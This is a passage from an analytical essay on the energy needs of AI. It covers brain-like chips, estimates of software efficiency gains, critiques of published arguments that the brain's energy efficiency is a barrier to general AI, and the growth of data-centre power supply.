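This second comparison favors NorthPole because GPUs are least efficient when they have to answer as fast as possible. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token for a 32-billion-parameter model on a busy B200. If energy falls in proportion to the number of parameters, a 3-billion-parameter model would use about 0.014 joules per token on the same chip, less than NorthPole used. NorthPole has an advantage when a few users need very fast replies, as a robot might, but it probably has none over a modern GPU with a full batch.

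NorthPole would also be awkward for large models. Kimi K2.5's 500 gigabytes of parameters would need more than 2,200 NorthPole cards, drawing about 94 kilowatts, while two Rubin GPUs could hold them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the more general problem, which is that the fast memory beside arithmetic units uses six transistors per bit and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. Even the Cerebras CS-3, a wafer-sized processor, may need external memory.

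Intel's Loihi 2 chip is closer to biology. Its artificial neurons send spikes, and a neuron that receives none does almost no work. In 2024, Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses that draws up to 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 such systems, which would draw 2 to 20 megawatts at full power. Rubin GPUs would need less power to store the same number of synapses.

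Intel says Hala Point can exceed 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about twice Rubin's listed figure. But Intel measured this on an artificial network with random inputs, after removing 90% of its connections. Such a network suits a chip that skips inactive neurons, and the result doesn't show how much energy Hala Point would save on useful work.

A 2025 experiment came closer to a useful test. Researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model for Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of conventional language models on a small GPU for portable devices. The GPU ran a different kind of model, so some of the saving may come from the model rather than the chip. The models were also tiny by current standards.

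Analog chips go furthest in combining memory with arithmetic. They store each parameter as the conductance of a tiny device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on the same wire add up. The chip therefore multiplies and adds without moving the parameters. But the devices are noisy, their conductance drifts over time, and converting the results back into digital numbers takes energy.

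IBM tested this approach in 2023 on a chip with 35 million such devices. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, and five chips together ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters almost as accurately as ordinary software. That efficiency is impressive for 14-nanometre technology, but it is less than twice Rubin's listed 8-bit figure, and Kimi K2.5 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the network tested.

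Brain-like chips could therefore be useful in small devices well before they compete with GPUs in data centres. They have helped less with learning, where the brain's energy advantage is greatest. NorthPole can only run networks trained on other computers, and the language models that have run on NorthPole and Loihi 2 began as models trained on conventional hardware.

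## Software efficiency: less computation for the same ability

Better chips reduce the energy a computer uses per operation, while better software reduces the number of operations a task takes. By most estimates, software has improved faster. Researchers usually call the software improvements algorithmic progress, although some of these gains come from better training data.

Researchers measure software efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how the computation needed to reach it changes over time. Suppose a training method from 2024 needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and one from 2025 needs 2.5 × 10²³. The newer method is four times as efficient. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the newer method gets the same result as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give with the older one, and so has 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of "effective compute".

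*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) contains the estimate that most later researchers compare their own with. It is based on over 200 test scores from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

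Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, rounds this to a threefold gain each year, which halves the computation needed every 7.6 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 59,000 in ten years, while chip efficiency growing at 40% a year improves about thirtyfold.

Ho's essay also collects other estimates of how much software efficiency improves each year in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Parker Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated threefold, while Ho and other colleagues estimated sixfold in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a general-knowledge exam, which suggests two- to fivefold. Such differences compound quickly, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast for AGI may have been too late partly because it assumed slower software progress.

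The highest figures describe how fast developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-safety research institute MIRI, bases its 60-fold annual figure on a weighted average over many levels of ability, although the median level gives only 16-fold.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation alone also doesn't produce abilities that no existing model has.

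All these estimates are shaky because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation, by the estimate Ho used. Extrapolating from that month would give a 240-million-fold gain each year, but OpenAI may have had better methods than xAI all along.

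Ho's 2024 estimate assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for better methods that might explain the steady threefold gain and found few that mattered much. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much extra computation the older versions needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

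The exception was the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Another change also helped more at large scale: in 2022 developers learned that they should train on more text relative to a model's size. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains were

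352 (transformer) × 3.7 (more text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

That is a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the change in the amount of text account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much apparent algorithmic progress comes from using the same idea in larger training runs rather than from new ideas. To adapt his example, suppose the transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small run in 2018 and 100 times as efficient in a large run in 2025. A developer who only made the run larger would seem to have made tenfold algorithmic progress.

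The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow. But these models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so the rate of progress from that baseline is zero because the advantage doesn't grow.

A software gain that appears only in huge training runs does little to reduce the energy used by small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, software efficiency may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware. If electricity shortages limited the size of training runs, they would also slow the software progress that depends on large runs.

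The weakness of this account is that it extrapolates from small networks. They had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the runs of 2023. Ho finds the explanation plausible but doesn't think one small study settles it. He also points out that abilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data.

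### Better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that recent models do well largely because developers train them on synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to raise test scores. Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on random web pages, would probably beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but the measurements leave out that skill because nobody thinks it is worth testing.

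Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They combined model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, then gave the resulting models ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over the period.

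This fits Gundlach and colleagues' results better than it might seem. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and both groups found only modest gains from later design changes.

The researchers' largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The researchers suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less because those models have enough capacity to learn from almost anything. Developers also can't keep improving the same web pages forever, although synthetic text might extend the supply of training data.

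### What the threefold figures count

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, is sceptical of the faster estimates. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the change in the amount of text, learning methods have become only about ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year.

In 2025 Amodei guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some hardware gains twice. Suppose a new chip can use shorter numbers, and engineers adapt the training software to use them, which makes training 1.3 times more efficient. The trend in chip efficiency already includes that gain, so a forecaster who also counts it as software progress will overestimate how fast energy use will fall. The recent move to 4-bit numbers creates this risk.

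As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the factor breaks down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (tuning for particular chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

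Training nanochat took three hours on eight H100s. At 700 watts each, those GPUs would use about 17 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in five weeks. The energy needed to train a model to a fixed standard can therefore become quite small, though the standard here, GPT-2's, was low.

### The price of running a model

Software has also made trained models cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about twelvefold a year on practice problems for AIME. They had too little data on the programming test SWE-bench Verified to be sure that the price fell.

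To estimate how much of this came from software, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins low. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models, while the price of computing hardware fell 1.43-fold:

4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2

Byrnes accepts this figure and attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their output improve too, and can then do what previously required a large model.

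A threefold fall in price doesn't necessarily mean a threefold fall in energy use, because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. A company that gets its chips at half price can charge much less without using any less energy.

A company can also lower its price by accepting a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among closed models with middling scores, but not among open models, and they suspect competition caused it. A chip shortage could have the opposite effect, raising prices while energy use per answer kept falling.

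### Measured energy at a fixed score

Direct measurements of energy suggest slower software progress than prices do. For *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran small models on about a million real and test questions, one at a time. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 4.2-fold a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, or 1.8-fold a year, and better hardware contributed a factor of 5.9.

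Even that 1.8-fold gain came from more correct answers, not from using less energy for the same work. The share of questions the models could handle rose from 23% to 71%, also a factor of 3.1.

The IEA says energy per AI task has fallen much faster, by at least tenfold a year, counting both hardware and software improvements.

Yang and Armour's data make it possible to compare two successive years at the same score. Take 48 correct answers on their 60 AIME problems, or 80%. Their most efficient model at this level, gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, used 1.5 watt-hours per correct answer:

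48 × 1.5 = 72 watt-hours

If software kept improving, a newer model should have needed less energy a year later on the same hardware:

| Yearly software gain | Energy for the same score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold, inferred from prices | 24 Wh |
| 1.8-fold, from accuracy per joule | 40 Wh |
| Best model actually tested | 72 Wh |

The last figure is still 72 because none of the newer models that scored at least 80% used less energy than gpt-oss-120b. Software progress may still have continued, since the test left out closed models and cut off long answers.

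Progress also comes in jumps. Across all their tests, Yang and Armour found no clear average trend in energy per point scored, but the best results were 5 to 32 times better than those of the oldest models. A user who always picks the most efficient model can get large gains that don't show up in the average.

### Why the newest systems use more

Developers often use efficiency gains to make models more capable rather than to save energy. Yang and Armour compared models with their direct predecessors and found that, with thinking turned off, the new models scored 7.6 points higher while using about the same amount of energy.

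Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. To show how both can happen, they give an example in which running a model becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score requires 100 times as much computation, so the best score costs ten times more than before.

Reasoning models can save energy in training but use more later. On some tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation. But they write much longer answers, so each question takes more energy to answer. Counting only training computation therefore overstates the gain in efficiency.

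Total energy use depends on the number of tasks as well:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in the previous year's tasks. This estimate is rough because data centres also train models. The number of active users only tripled, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use, such as agents and video.

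The energy gap between machines and the brain at a particular skill can shrink even while total energy use rises. Suppose the first system that can do a certain job as well as a person draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. If software became three times as efficient each year, the same work would need only 20 watts after a little over six years. At 1.8 times a year, reaching 20 watts would take almost 12 years. Better chips would shorten both periods. Data centres might still use more electricity than ever, because people would run many copies of the system or build a more capable one.

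We can't use the falling cost of existing skills to predict how much energy the first general system will need. But this decline does mean that the first system can be very inefficient, as long as someone can afford to run it, and that its energy use will probably fall afterwards.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates to conclude that software efficiency on fixed tasks improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Over roughly the same period, staffing at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Companies can't keep hiring at that pace for long, so progress may slow unless AI systems take over more of the research.

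## Published arguments that energy is a barrier, and whether electricity can be scaled up

According to two published arguments, computers would need at least a trillion times as much energy as the brain, and machines are unlikely to match the human mind soon. Chips and software become more efficient every year, but that wouldn't help much if the gap were that large.

### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, made the argument in a single paragraph of a short essay on thinking machines. It has four steps:

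1. With current technology, a computer that had the storage and processing ability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. That is within a factor of two of the power all of humanity uses.
2. The brain uses about 10 watts, so the gap is a factor of 10¹².
3. The number of operations a computer can do per watt doubles about every three years.
4. A factor of 10¹² is about 40 doublings (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), and 40 doublings take 120 years.

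On this schedule, computers would match the brain's power use in about 2135. Krauss thought even that was optimistic, because each doubling needs a fairly radical change in technology, and he considered 40 doublings extremely unlikely without a change in how computers compute. Still, he could imagine no other obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, and he was excited about the idea.

The arithmetic is correct, but Krauss didn't explain where the 10 terawatts came from, and the other steps depend on it.

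He also calculated when a computer would use as little power as a brain, not when one could first do what a brain does. The 120 years would be a forecast for thinking machines only if nobody could supply them with more power than a brain uses.

### Sandberg's reply

Sandberg's figure of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second for Krauss's computer is based on the 25 billionths of a joule that an average computer then used per operation. At the roughly one billionth of a joule that Sandberg gives for GPUs, 10 terawatts would power 10²² operations per second.

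Both figures are above most estimates of the brain's computation. The median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected was 10¹⁸. Sandberg knew of only one estimate as high as Krauss's, and it was based on far more computing elements than the brain has neurons, possibly including individual proteins.

Sandberg used speech recognition as a rough check on how much computing the brain needs. In 2015, a GPU performing about 10¹¹ FLOP/s could transcribe speech fairly well. If the whole brain needed 10²² FLOP/s, understanding speech would take only a hundred-billionth of its computing, which seems far too little.

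Sandberg also thought Krauss's doubling time of three years was too long, because efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years. At that rate, forty doublings would take 63 years instead of 120. Krauss was probably closer, since the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000. The efficiency of AI chips has since improved faster than that.

Sandberg's main objection is that a machine doesn't have to think the way a person does. Sorting a thousand-item list takes about an hour for a person, who must look at and move the items one at a time. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 150-watt laptop processor can finish in less than a millisecond, using under 0.15 joules, or about 500,000 times less energy.

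Most thinking isn't like sorting, and a computer can easily be less efficient than a person at other tasks. But the example makes it hard to argue that a machine must use a fixed amount of energy for each mental task. Sandberg argues that the brain proves a system that efficient is possible, and that other systems could be far more or far less efficient.

### Redoing the sum

Sandberg warns that anyone who calculates the energy from an assumed number of brain operations can get any answer they like. The table repeats Krauss's calculation with different assumptions. Every row except the first uses a 20-watt brain and the H100's peak efficiency with 16-bit numbers.

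| Computation needed | Power | Gap | Doublings | Years at 3 per doubling | Years at 2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss's original | 10 TW | 10¹² | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 710 W | 36 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 290 MW | 14 million | 24 | 71 | 48 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 710 MW | 36 million | 25 | 75 | 50 |

With Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation, the wait falls from 120 years to about ten, counted from the H100's release in 2022. But this uses the chip's peak speed, which overstates its performance in practice. If the real gap is closer to a factor of 500, as it was for the busy server that Luo and colleagues measured, closing it takes nine doublings, or 18 years.

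The third row uses the number of operations that Sandberg inferred from Krauss's figure. The power needed falls from Krauss's 10 terawatts to 290 megawatts, mainly because an AI chip using low-precision numbers is tens of thousands of times more efficient than the average computer of 2015. Several existing data centres have more power than that.

Krauss was right that 40 doublings would require a different kind of computer. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ordinary chip technology could still become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100 (between seven and eight doublings). That would close a 36-fold efficiency gap but fall far short of closing a 36-million-fold one. So if the brain really performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a 20-watt artificial brain is probably a very long way off, but the need for electricity shouldn't long delay one that uses 710 megawatts.

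### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan give a more detailed argument and state their inputs. They write about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system significantly more intelligent than people, but they say current chips are also a serious barrier to any general AI.

They consider a machine as intelligent as a person only if it matches the complexity of the brain's computation at the brain's speed. They therefore do not accept success in limited areas, such as solving a maze or producing text, as evidence of such intelligence.

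To compare the two sides, they need to know how much computation a brain gets from each joule. They doubt that FLOP can measure this, since the brain doesn't work with the kind of numbers computers do. They propose looking for a "bioflop", a basic unit of biological computation, which they expect to be continuous rather than digital. But they don't give it a value, and Chiel and colleagues still described it as hypothetical in 2026.

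Without that unit, Stiefel and Coggan measure the brain's advantage by looking at how much power a computer needs to simulate one. They put the result into what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

Despite the name, the result is a power in watts. These are the inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
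| E(brain) | power of one human brain | 12 W |
| f | how many times more efficiently a brain computes than a computer | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| G | number of people the ASI has to outperform together | 8 billion |
| s | how far it has to exceed them | 3 |

The value of s comes from chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third as large as ours. Stiefel and Coggan assume that an ASI would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed them. Multiplying the four values gives

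12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

That is about 2% of the Sun's total output. If the machine has to outperform only one person, G is 1 and the required power falls to 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 970 terawatts. That is still about 800 times the United States' electricity generating capacity in 2022, which was about 1.2 terawatts.

### The Blue Brain figures

Nearly all of the result comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan base on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate an entire mouse brain in biological detail. One of its simulations, of 10 million neurons, drew 270 kilowatts, performed about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity.

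A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they multiply the power by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts. They then say that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient. But the simulation also ran about 30,000 times too slowly, and running it at the brain's speed would take about 30,000 times as much power:

9 × 10⁸ × 3 × 10⁴ = 2.7 × 10¹³

The correction for speed is reasonable, but the first number is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed value. Stiefel and Coggan's own energy figures confirm the lower result. Simulating one second of human thought takes 7.7 × 10¹³ joules by their estimate, while a real brain uses 12 joules in a second, so the ratio is about 6.4 × 10¹².

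With this correction, a machine that outperformed one person would need about 240 terawatts instead of 970. That is still about 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

The choice of hardware matters more. The Blue Brain computer performed about 5 billion FLOP per joule in this simulation. Frontier, the supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan describe as the fastest at the time, performed about 80 billion. An H100 can perform up to 1.4 trillion with 16-bit numbers, although those may not be precise enough to simulate detailed biology.

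### Is a simulation the right requirement?

To run at the brain's real speed, the simulation would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s for a whole human brain, or 4 × 10¹² for each neuron. The per-neuron figure is close to the very rough estimate for a detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron, and the whole-brain figure is more than a million times the top of Carlsmith's range. So f measures what it takes to simulate the biology of neurons on a computer.

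This is a poor way to measure how efficiently a computer could do the brain's work. A laptop can add two numbers directly, but it could also add them by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which would take far more energy than the calculator uses. If we counted only the energy used by the simulation, as Stiefel and Coggan's method does, we would conclude that calculators are vastly more efficient than laptops at arithmetic.

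Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine doesn't have to reproduce the brain's exact structure, but they say it would have to perform the same amount of computation. In their view, highly simplified neurons won't be enough, because real ones also process information through changes in their proteins, genes and chemical signals. They consider their estimate a lower bound, since the Blue Brain simulation leaves out many of these processes. They add that even if leaving out biological detail made the machine a thousand times more efficient, it would still need far too much power.

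The disagreement is therefore about how much detail a machine can leave out. If leaving out detail reduces the computation by only a factor of a thousand, the gap remains enormous. Carlsmith's middle estimate implies a reduction by a factor of about 400 million.

Stiefel and Coggan support their position by comparing a car with an ox. The two work very differently, but both use the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. The comparison fails for thinking. Friction and the cart's weight determine how much work the ox must do, but nothing similar determines how many operations a mental task takes. For example, different methods of sorting the same list can take very different numbers of steps.

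Their ratio can also be tested on a task that computers already do. A brain running at 12 watts uses 720 joules during a minute spent writing a short reply. If a computer needed 2.7 × 10¹³ times as much, the reply would take about 5.4 terawatt-hours, but the median Gemini prompt takes 0.24 watt-hours. The world's AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which would have been enough for about 29 replies at that ratio.

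Stiefel and Coggan would presumably answer that producing text is one of the limited abilities they exclude. They want a machine to reproduce the highest human abilities, including acting on its own and adapting to new situations. Their position is consistent, but it makes the equation hard to test. Each time a machine learns to do something with little energy, a defender can say that the remaining abilities need the full computation. Stiefel and Coggan wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath took more computation than any advanced AI system could perform. Building a footpath is physical work, where the energy argument is still strongest.

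### Outperforming everyone at once

The remaining inputs, G and s, concern how intelligent the system has to be. Stiefel and Coggan include all of humanity because people achieve much more in groups than alone. They admit that ten people don't produce ten times the thought of one, and they offer the total only as a rough estimate.

Suppose we keep their equation but use 710 watts per brain, which is what an H100 would need for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

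| What the system has to exceed threefold | Power for the chips |
|---|---|
| One person | 2.1 kW |
| 10,000 researchers | 21 MW |
| 8 billion people | 17 TW |

The last figure is almost five times the world's average electricity generation. So even with a modest estimate of the brain's computation, the world doesn't generate enough electricity for current chips to match everyone's thinking at once. But no scientific or engineering project uses anything like eight billion people. A system that could outperform 10,000 good researchers would be superintelligent by most definitions, and it would need about as much power as Frontier.

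Stiefel and Coggan also argued that superintelligence was unlikely to emerge by chance from other AI research. They wrote that general AI was a niche that got little attention, whereas nuclear weapons and particle colliders had required huge, concentrated efforts. This argument is weaker now, because investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of that investment goes towards serving today's products, but the same machines can also train more general systems.

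### The 2026 follow-up

Coggan returned to the argument in the paper with Chiel and colleagues. They report that, according to the Erasi equation, mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They then apply the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve. On energy grounds alone, they say, the progress made in the scenario by a superintelligence called Agent 4 is "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures".

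They don't calculate how much power Agent 4 would need or compare it with the power of the data centres that might run it. The claim relies on the earlier ratio, and therefore assumes that a machine has to do as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain.

The paper's other evidence about energy is also weak on this point. It puts the energy cost of running an early version of ChatGPT at about $700,000 a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 7 gigawatt-hours a day, enough for 23 billion replies at 0.3 watt-hours each. An older system may have used several times more energy per reply, but even then the $700,000 probably includes costs other than electricity.

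Their criticism of current AI is more convincing as an argument about efficiency. They point out, for example, that energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons in dense AI chips, but only in proportion to the number of neurons in brains. They also concede that many of the brain's methods would bring little benefit on today's GPUs, which weren't designed for them. All of this could be true and general AI could still be possible on existing hardware.

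### What a brain's worth of electricity costs

Both arguments assume that people can't make up for inefficient machines by using more electricity. For a single system, this depends first on whether the electricity costs more than the work is worth.

Byrnes points out that electricity for a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. The table extends this calculation at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The last column spreads the $30,000 price of an H100 over five years of continuous use.

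| Machine's power ÷ brain's | Power | Electricity per hour | Chips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 710 W | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | $2 | $20 |
| 10,000 | 200 kW | $20 | $200 |
| 1 million | 20 MW | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 36 million | 710 MW | $71,000 | $700,000 |

At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity costs $20 an hour. That is more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 but less than most lawyers or engineers earn. Cooling and other overheads would roughly double the electricity cost.

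The chips cost about ten times as much as the electricity, so their cost becomes prohibitive first. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would cost a little over $20 an hour in total, and one that used 10,000 times would cost more than $200, which is too much for most jobs. The economic limit for replacing ordinary professional work is therefore probably a few thousand times the brain's power, unless the machine works faster or better than a person.

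A developer could justify spending much more on the first such system. Even if it used a million times the brain's power, its electricity would cost about $18 million a year, less than the $25 million to $62 million that Epoch AI estimates for the electricity used to train Grok 4. Such a machine would be too expensive to use as an office assistant, but it might be worth running on an important scientific problem. Other developers would also learn from it that general AI was possible, and could then work on making it cheaper.

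The last row assumes that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, and at that level cost becomes a serious barrier. Running the machine for a year would take about $600 million of electricity and about $6 billion of chips.

### How fast the power supply is growing

According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

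The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, which is fast for projects of this size. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and about 0.8 by November.

New Carlisle currently holds the power record at about 1.0 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, and New Carlisle to reach 1.9 gigawatts that year. Under these plans, the record would double only about every 16 months from now on. Companies could still announce a larger site, but they would have to start soon to finish it by mid-2028.

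The world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates this from AI chip sales, applying a multiplier of 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. New York State uses about 31 gigawatts at its peak, and the Netherlands about 19.

AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 18 gigawatts, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. That average is below capacity, partly because capacity grew during the year and partly because data centres don't run at full power all the time.

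Forecasts for 2030 vary widely. In the IEA's base case, reported by Our World in Data, AI-focused data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Some consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. A 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, described by the American Public Power Association, covers only the United States. The highest forecast comes from the research organisation RAND, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

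| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA base case | AI-focused data centres, worldwide | 53 GW on average |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI capacity, United States | more than 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, if the trend continues | AI data centres, United States | up to 100 GW |
| RAND | AI data centres, worldwide | up to 327 GW |

The forecasts are not directly comparable, because the IEA's is for average use and the others are for capacity or demand. RAND's forecast for 2030 is almost five times its forecast of 68 gigawatts for 2027. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

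Training a single model may take a growing share of this. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Ostrovsky gives 10 gigawatts for training a leading model by then. A three-month run at 10 gigawatts would use about 22 terawatt-hours, or 70 times as much as Grok 4's training.

The largest power plant in the United States can generate only about 7 gigawatts. To use more power than that, developers could connect several data centres with fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them. Epoch AI has outlined such a training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

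### What could slow it down

Some analysts think electricity will hold AI back. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably be able to supply enough, because energy is cheap compared with chips, and a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power.

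Ostrovsky is probably right about the price, but companies can't always get electricity quickly, even when they can afford it. They have had to wait for connections to the grid, and many have turned to generating their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

That solution requires turbines. *The Great Power Up*, by the US law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that waiting times for large transformers have grown from months to years and that gas turbines are even harder to get. *Out of Thin Air*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that these shortages won't fully end for several years.

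Electricity supply can grow quickly when the equipment is available. Works in Progress reports that maximum solar output in Texas rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. But AI training needs steady power for weeks, while solar panels produce nothing at night and most batteries run out after a few hours.

Data centres could also draw more power from the existing grid, because utilities build it to meet a few hours of very high demand each year. If data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. The cut is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, but engineers have begun working on the technical problems.

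Demand is also concentrated in a few places. Data centres of all kinds use 5% of electricity in the US but more than a quarter in Virginia. In Ireland they use over 20%. The grid around a planned site can therefore have no electricity to spare even if the country has plenty overall.

Local opposition can stop a project that has money and equipment, and in some places residents have good reasons to object. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung diseases, rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines there. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, though some industry observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead.

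Financing could also become a limit. The five largest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in. But after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

These problems could delay new data centres by years. Such delays would matter most if general AI needed far more power than current sites have, and less if it needed only better software on existing computers.

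### One system or millions

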